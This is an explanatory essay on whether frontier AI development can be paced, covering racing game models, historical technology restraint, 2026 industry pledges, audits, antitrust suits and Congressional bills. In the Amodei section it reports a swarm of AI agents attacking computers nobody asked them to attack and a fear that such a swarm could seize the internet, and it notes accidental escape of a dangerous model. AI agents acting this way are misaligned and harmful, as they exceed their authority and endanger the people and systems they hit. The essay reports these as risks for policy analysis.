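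These games all treat the pace of development as a single decision, but real developers can change it every month and respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, which ends when someone builds AGI. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, each country also earns a payoff every round until AGI arrives: 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both race, and 2 if it races alone. Each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to race in every round after the other breaks this promise. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, keeping the promise is worth 15 and breaking it is worth about 11. If the chance is one in two, keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it is worth 7.25. Developers may therefore keep such promises while AGI seems distant but break them once they think it is close.

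### When would profit-seeking companies pace themselves?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race with no finish line. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm.

A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. This rate may rise as the frontier gets further ahead of the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing models are still above the threshold.

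A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate a and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate b, so if both firms advance together by one unit, their profits grow at the rate a − b. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, larger than a − b.

Suppose that both firms are exactly at the safety threshold and have to choose between two futures. They can pace together, advancing at speed g so that they stay at the threshold and face no danger. Their profits then grow at g(a − b) a year. For each dollar of current annual profit, the stream is worth

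1 / (r − g(a − b)).

Or they can race together at speed 1. Their profits grow faster, at a − b, but they leave the threshold behind and face a hazard h, which for simplicity stays constant. A yearly chance of losing everything reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so the stream is worth

1 / (r − (a − b) + h).

Pacing is at least as good as racing if its denominator is no larger:

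r − g(a − b) ≤ r − (a − b) + h.

The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. They prefer to pace only if the hazard is at least that large.

For example, let r = 0.12, g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.1, with time in years. Pacing is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.05), or about 14.3 years of current profit. Racing would be worth 50 years of current profit if it were safe. The two are worth the same when the hazard is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5% a year, which means about a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. If the hazard were slightly lower, two firms that cared only about their profits would both prefer to race, so they would not face a dilemma. The rest of society would bear most of the harm, an externality that the firms' calculation leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted some of that harm would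 find it easier to pace.

Whether the firms pace also depends on how each responds to the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not. If the hazard is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. With a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 5% and 10% a year.

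| Hazard while racing, per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 25.0 | Only racing |
| 8% | 14.3 | 10.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 14.3 | 7.1 | Only pacing |

The middle region resembles the assurance game. Both firms would be better off pacing, and neither can gain by starting to race, because its rival would see this and immediately do the same. But if both are already racing, neither can reach the better outcome by slowing down on its own.

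The upper boundary depends only on *a*, because it concerns a firm whose rival will race regardless. Suppose this firm is slightly ahead and slows down for a while, giving up one unit of capability and about 20% of its profit from then on. A racing firm moves away from the threshold at 1 − g, or half a unit a year, so being one unit lower spares it two years of exposure. At a 12% hazard, avoiding those two years is worth about 24%, so the firm gains by slowing down even though its rival races. At an 8% hazard, avoiding them is worth only 16%, so the firm keeps racing.

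Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the lower boundary in this example would fall from 5% to 1%, because firms that keep to the threshold would give up much less growth. Governments could therefore encourage pacing by paying for safety research, without regulating speed.

The calculation starts at the threshold, but the frontier may already be beyond it. Two evenly matched firms would then have to pause and accept some danger while safety caught up. With the 8% hazard, they would pause only if catching up took about three years or less. If today's models are already far ahead of what safety methods can handle, we should expect less voluntary restraint than the table suggests.

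### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

A pacing firm is safe from being overtaken only if it can see what its rival is doing. Companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. During the delay, the model is invisible to the rival, brings in no profit and creates no danger.

A firm that secretly speeds up gains a head start before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but neither firm can exceed the maximum speed, so the rival never catches up if the cheat keeps going. The cheat earns higher profits until a disaster happens. A longer delay before the rival notices means a bigger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat. A game that looked like an assurance game when everything was visible therefore comes to resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

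In the example above, pacing at a 7% hazard holds if the delay is no longer than about six and a half years. At 5.5%, the limit is about a year and a half, and at the 5% boundary any delay is too long. Above 10%, pacing can hold however long the delay. Secrecy does the most damage, and an outside inspector would help most, when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, inside the companies to track their unreleased work.

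Their assumption that undeployed models are harmless is optimistic. Critch and Krueger describe a dangerous system that gets out by mistake, which would do its damage before its developer chose to release it. If undeployed models can be dangerous, two firms racing in secret both risk disaster before either has a reason to respond.

### What would a common speed limit achieve?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. The race covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research, while 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the prospects of all three.

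In Gan's main scenario, racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%. The rule would allow only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is closer to pausing than to slowing down. The companies would still finish the takeoff in under six years because their total computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the takeoff by at most a year, the risk would fall only to 47%.

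The gap arises because a company and the industry weigh a month's delay differently. The industry as a whole would accept another month if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. A single racing company would need a reduction of 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, with the rest falling on its two rivals, and because it fears losing a commercial prize. Gan assumes that a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning that prize by 2.5. If speed did not affect who won, the companies would slow down almost as much as under the common rule, and the risk would be 12%.

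One company's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If it cuts its research to the level the rule would require, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction under the common rule, though a fall of 18 points would still matter if it were real. Most of the fall comes from Gan's assumption that each company produces a third of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable model in the world, so if two firms are level and one stops, the world becomes just as dangerous as the other continues. The case for unilateral restraint therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from the leader alone or from every frontier project. If any company can have a careless accident, Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth.

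Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. If the audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be about 4%.

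This result shows how safety work can encourage speed, but the companies in it have no computing power left for customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. Real companies need that revenue, which limits how much computing power they could shift into research.

Publishing research could work better than audits. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the results too.

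The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and none of these figures is a forecast. Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, and sets the strength of commercial competition to produce that share. The model therefore shows what would follow if companies raced that fast for the reasons Gan gives, but it doesn't predict how fast they will race.

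The model's results depend heavily on the starting level of danger. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, no commercial contest in the model is strong enough to make companies race at the assumed speed. The same is true if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

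The results depend even more on how much people learn about safety during a delay. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Gan again relied on the AI Futures Project's scenario, choosing this rate of learning to match its guess that strict safety rules would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If people learned nothing during a delay, it would only prolong the time spent with dangerous AI models, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

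## Have countries or industries ever given up a technology they wanted?

Vinge's claim that nobody passes up a large enough advantage is partly about history. People have abandoned, paused or slowed many technologies that somebody wanted. It is less clear that any of these technologies resembled AI.

### Lists of past restraint

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI experts, listed about ten kinds of technology in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She guessed that each was valuable but was advancing much more slowly than it could, because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, human cloning, fracking and much medical research. American regulators, she notes, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

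Her research group, AI Impacts, then set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then estimate the value at stake. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases the group had investigated and about a dozen it had not. The three were nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose.

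Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has done the broadest survey. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for Verfassungsblog, covers technologies that people delayed or dropped for any reason. He has put his full list at about 160 candidates, many of which he had not yet analysed. They include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Other cases have little to do with caution. France, for example, dropped its hovertrains because of conflicts of interest among officials.

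None of these lists shows how often people give up a tempting technology. Nobody has counted the ones people went on to build, so we can't compare the 160 with a total. The individual cases are more informative.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A scientist at another laboratory feared that the bacteria might spread cancer, and she and Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had spliced DNA from different species and copied it in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the danger. One type gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics,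 and the other used DNA from animal viruses.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, over some loud objections, to resume under strict guidelines. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says that everyone observed the moratorium, and *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper by Cook-Deegan for an American ethics commission, also reports no known violations. Scientists had a personal reason to comply, since they would have been the first to catch anything they created. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

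Commercial interest was already growing. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the call for that moratorium. Compliance slipped once the race to clone the insulin gene began. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They broke the rule by mistake, but according to Yi they kept working with the results for weeks after they learned of the mistake. An observer in a laboratory there found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In 1980, a Los Angeles doctor, Martin Cline, deliberately broke the guidelines by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He lost his department chair and several grants as a result.

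Genentech, founded in 1976, legally avoided the strictest rules by building an insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking one from living cells. This also turned out to be a good route to a product. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have accepted a heavier or permanent burden, given the rewards on offer. The feared diseases never appeared in hundreds of millions of experiments.

### Biological weapons

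President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, the precedent Bill Joy relied on. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. The convention bans the development and production of these weapons, but *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that it allowed no inspections.

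The Soviet Union also signed, but cheated on a huge scale. Researcher Milton Leitenberg described 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, in his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that while Western biologists worried about accidents with recombinant DNA, the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to make weapons with it. Two senior scientists exposed the wider effort when they defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, according to a 2019 presentation by CISSM, a security research centre in Maryland. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Russia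 later went back to denying it.

Cheating was easy to hide because vaccines and biological weapons take much the same equipment and skills to make. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) says Western governments also stopped looking for it, closing intelligence desks after 1969 and assuming that only nuclear weapons mattered. It adds that Nixon's announcement wrongly left the impression that the American biological weapons had never worked. The United States therefore gave up a usable weapon, but it kept its nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful.

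### Nuclear weapons and nuclear tests

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. China would presumably see an AI agreement that froze an American lead much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

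Countries without the bomb showed more restraint. Maas estimates that governments started or considered 31 to 38 national nuclear weapons programmes, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Many of these governments could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection instead. South Africa went furthest and dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. But none of the countries leading the nuclear race gave up its arsenal, and restraint by the leaders matters most for frontier AI.

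In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. The treaty allowed underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the three countries used them to continue developing warheads. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

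### Editing the human germline

Genetic changes to eggs, sperm or early embryos (the germline) pass to later generations. Cook-Deegan found in 1997 that every country that had explicitly considered such changes had restricted them. Germany made them a crime, while the American review committee said only that it would not consider proposals "at present". When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made the work much easier, scientists called for a ban. *Trust in Science* (2017) compares the steps they took to those taken in 1974.

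In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. Restrictions had failed to stop him, and most of the world learned of his work only after the girls were born. Still, no country has set up a programme to produce gene-edited children. Grace finds this notable because nations have held back without any formal agreement, even though genetic improvement might make them more competitive.

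But the temptation has been modest so far. Any national advantage would take a generation to appear, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. Cook-Deegan describes a case where screening was a poor substitute. Doctors had proposed moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg, so that her children would not inherit a disease carried outside the nucleus. The German ban very likely covered this, although its drafters had been thinking of gene splicing. These patients had a clear need and no good alternative, and in 2015 Britain changed its law to allow such treatment.

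### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet. Britain's *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that both countries began building ships like it. Prasad and Welch quote an exchange in which the British official Charles Hardinge asked Kaiser Wilhelm II to stop building ships or build fewer. The Kaiser answered that Germany would rather fight, because this was a question of "national honour and dignity". In 1912 and 1913 Winston Churchill, by then in charge of the British navy, publicly suggested that both countries stop building battleships for a year, but Germany did not accept.

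Britain and Germany failed to agree on limits to their fleets before 1914, even though only two countries were involved and each could count the ships in the other's yards. Britain imported much of its food by sea and would not accept a German fleet equal to its own, and Germany would not agree to remain permanently weaker. The main naval powers did agree to limit battleships in 1922, after a ruinous war, but they then competed in building cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number.

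### How AI compares

| Case | Expected benefit | Could others see cheating? | Who had to agree | Substitutes | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | Partly, since scientists publish | Scientists in one field | Other experiments | Seven months, as planned |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Hardly | Every state able to make them | Nuclear weapons | Not in the Soviet Union |
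| Nuclear tests above ground | Better warheads | Yes | Five nuclear powers | Underground tests | Yes, among the three signatories |
| New national nuclear arsenals | Security and prestige | Often | Each state, under foreign pressure | An ally's protection | Mostly |
| Germline editing | Small so far | Often only after a birth | Every country with the skills | Embryo screening | Mostly, with a breach in 2018 |
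| Battleships before 1914 | Survival for Britain, status for Germany | Yes | Two states | None for Britain | Never began |

Wherever restraint lasted, those who accepted it had another way to get much of what they wanted, though the Soviet programme shows that a substitute isn't always enough. Existing AI models and specialised systems could provide some of the benefits of more capable ones. But a government that fears a rival's superior AI has no obvious substitute except an agreement that stops the rival too.

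The expected benefit of AI is larger than in most of these cases, and its developers are already collecting part of it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but no company could charge the world for it. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would collect the gains the best reason to question whether its three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Maas adds that past projects were easier to drop when they needed long development with nothing to sell along the way, and when one institution controlled them. Frontier developers sell each new generation of models, and no single institution controls the field. Companies do withdraw individual AI products, but dropping a failed product is a much smaller step than giving up research. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined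 91 abandoned systems and found that 77 had already been in use.

In some respects, cheating on an AI agreement would be easier to detect than Soviet weapons work was. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments could track the most advanced chips because few firms can make them. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a promise to delete a dangerous model would be very hard to check.

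AI has a handful of frontier developers and two leading states, which looks like a manageable number of parties. Governments restrained nuclear power and medical trials through domestic regulation. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about restraining AI companies the same way, but much less optimistic about agreements between countries. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

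Limits on AI may also need stricter compliance. Partial restraint on nuclear power still helps, because two power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. In that case, restraint that mostly held, as it did with germline editing, would not be enough.

### Two readings of the record

Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most of us think. Her evidence includes the neglect of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This delay shows that people don't always rush to develop a technology, even when it would be very valuable.

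Sceptics can answer that the successes involved less money or clearer evidence of harm. The point about money is mostly right. Perhaps the best counterexample, which AI Impacts lists but has not investigated, is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans. An industry gave up a profitable product under a treaty signed in 1987, but scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers could sell replacements. The point about evidence is weaker, because the biologists of 1974 stopped certain experiments over a danger that nobody had demonstrated, though only for a few months. The record gives more support to a short pause in AI research than to abandoning it.

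The historical record is skewed in both directions. Maas argues that it understates restraint, because a weapon that nobody built leaves at most a file in an archive, while a failed treaty becomes famous. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, as they did with the American biological weapons. On the other hand, Grace, Maas and AI Impacts were all looking for restraint, and some of the technologies they found may simply have failed. Maas says electric cars lost out in the early 1900s partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but electric cars also had poor batteries. Successful cheating can also be mistaken for restraint, so a survey of abandoned weapons written in 1988 could have wrongly included the Soviet biological programme.

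## Can rival AI developers agree to slow down?

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said publicly, within hours of each other, that AI development should slow down. To reach an agreement, they would have to define a limit precisely enough that everyone could tell when someone had exceeded it. They would also need a way to check on each other, because a developer that could hide its work could gain by cheating, and a penalty for any that cheated. Companies would need legal permission, since the law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back. And enough developers would have to join that outsiders couldn't take the lead. Attempts since 2023 have met some of these conditions, but none has met all of them.

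### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if that could not happen quickly.

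No major developer paused. The letter contained no measure of "more powerful", no way to verify a pause and no reason for any developer to go first. Musk himself was setting up a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a few weeks later that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI could perhaps have promised a pause without giving up much, but it did not.

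Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody could say what to do with the extra months, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair objection to pausing for laboratory research, but the signers also wanted time to set up auditors and regulators. That does not require a powerful model, and three years later Amodei was asking for both.

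### The calls of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible, because competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever added that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

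Signing required little of these people, but it showed that some people at the top of the industry wanted a slower pace. Altman was more guarded. When asked in Washington about deceleration, he said he "wouldn't use the word" but that there was a need to pace AI as models became more capable (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*).

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought the risk would be much smaller if slowing down gained even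 an extra year or two for safety work.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators. These outsiders would work inside each company, with much the same access as its employees, and report whether it keeps its safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and its allies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

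Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did too, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists President Trump's opposition among the obstacles, along with foreign competition and the profit motive.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but does not think the industry should set its own pace. He points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. OpenAI postponed its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors and presented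 a range of more autonomous products the same day.

### How much slower?

A promise to limit "unchecked AI progress" doesn't specify what a developer may not do. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. According to Parekh, the wait would be 60 to 90 days. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

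Anthropic adopted a 14-day version immediately. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research how to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

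In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where driving slightly slower doesn't help much and the only safe choice is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point he fears.

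Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to roughly 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

The longer waits would be hard to sustain unless China joined them. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so Chinese developers could catch up before the sixth wait ended, unless having less to copy slowed them down too. Twelve weeks of waiting would preserve most of the lead but give safety researchers little extra time.

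Anthropic's six-week training delay is the best evidence here that a leading company can show unilateral restraint. In February it had dropped its promise to pause because its competitors might not, and they were still free to continue in November. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that can keep selling its existing models, and Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Although he is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, he still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and so largely accepts the persistence claim.

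### Who would check, and who would punish?

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could tell whether a company was using a new model for research during the waiting period, while people outside the company could not. But they depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one who believed they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

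Amodei models his evaluators on the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but cannot fine anyone. Publicity might still hurt a company that sells itself on safety, as Anthropic does, but it would do less harm to one that had never made such promises.

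The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. Trump signed it on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems.
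- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

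*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors alone would not slow anyone down, as Gan's model of the accord illustrates. But if Congress or the companies later adopted a speed limit, the auditors would already be in place to check compliance.

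### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

Antitrust law is meant to make companies compete, and an agreement between rivals to hold back their products is the kind of conduct it forbids. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely in public, on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders responded to Amodei's essay by agreeing with it. Under such a deal, subscribers would get less for their money than if the companies had competed.

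The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Each company may lawfully slow down on its own, even after reading a rival's essay. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to support a claim of conspiracy. Posts that welcome a general idea, without a number or a date, seem to be weak evidence of an agreement. A definite limit, such as a common waiting period, would make an agreement enforceable, but it would also make the case against the companies much stronger.

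A safety motive might not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down. A society of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that companies could not reopen the question on grounds of safety.

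Companies may lobby together for regulation, and the plaintiffs do not object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. He is probably right about audits and shared safety research, but a joint limit on the speed of development is legally riskier.

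No court had ruled on the claim when the companies signed the White House accord eleven days later. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't protect them from private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act of 1950 could protect such agreements, because it lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it for AI, officials would have to argue that slowing AI down served national defence, the opposite of what this administration has said.

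### The bills before Congress

A law could set the limit and punish violations. Companies would then not have to agree among themselves, and they would face no antitrust claim for obeying the law. By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests models | Main requirement | Limit on pace |
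|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Regulator could limit growth in capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

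The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what an agreement to slow down would need. The regulator could cap how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources the company uses to develop them. The regulator could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

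The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei feared a catastrophic swarm sooner than that, within six to twelve months. The draft has one Republican backer, and to become law it needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July because they wanted uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, however, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws.

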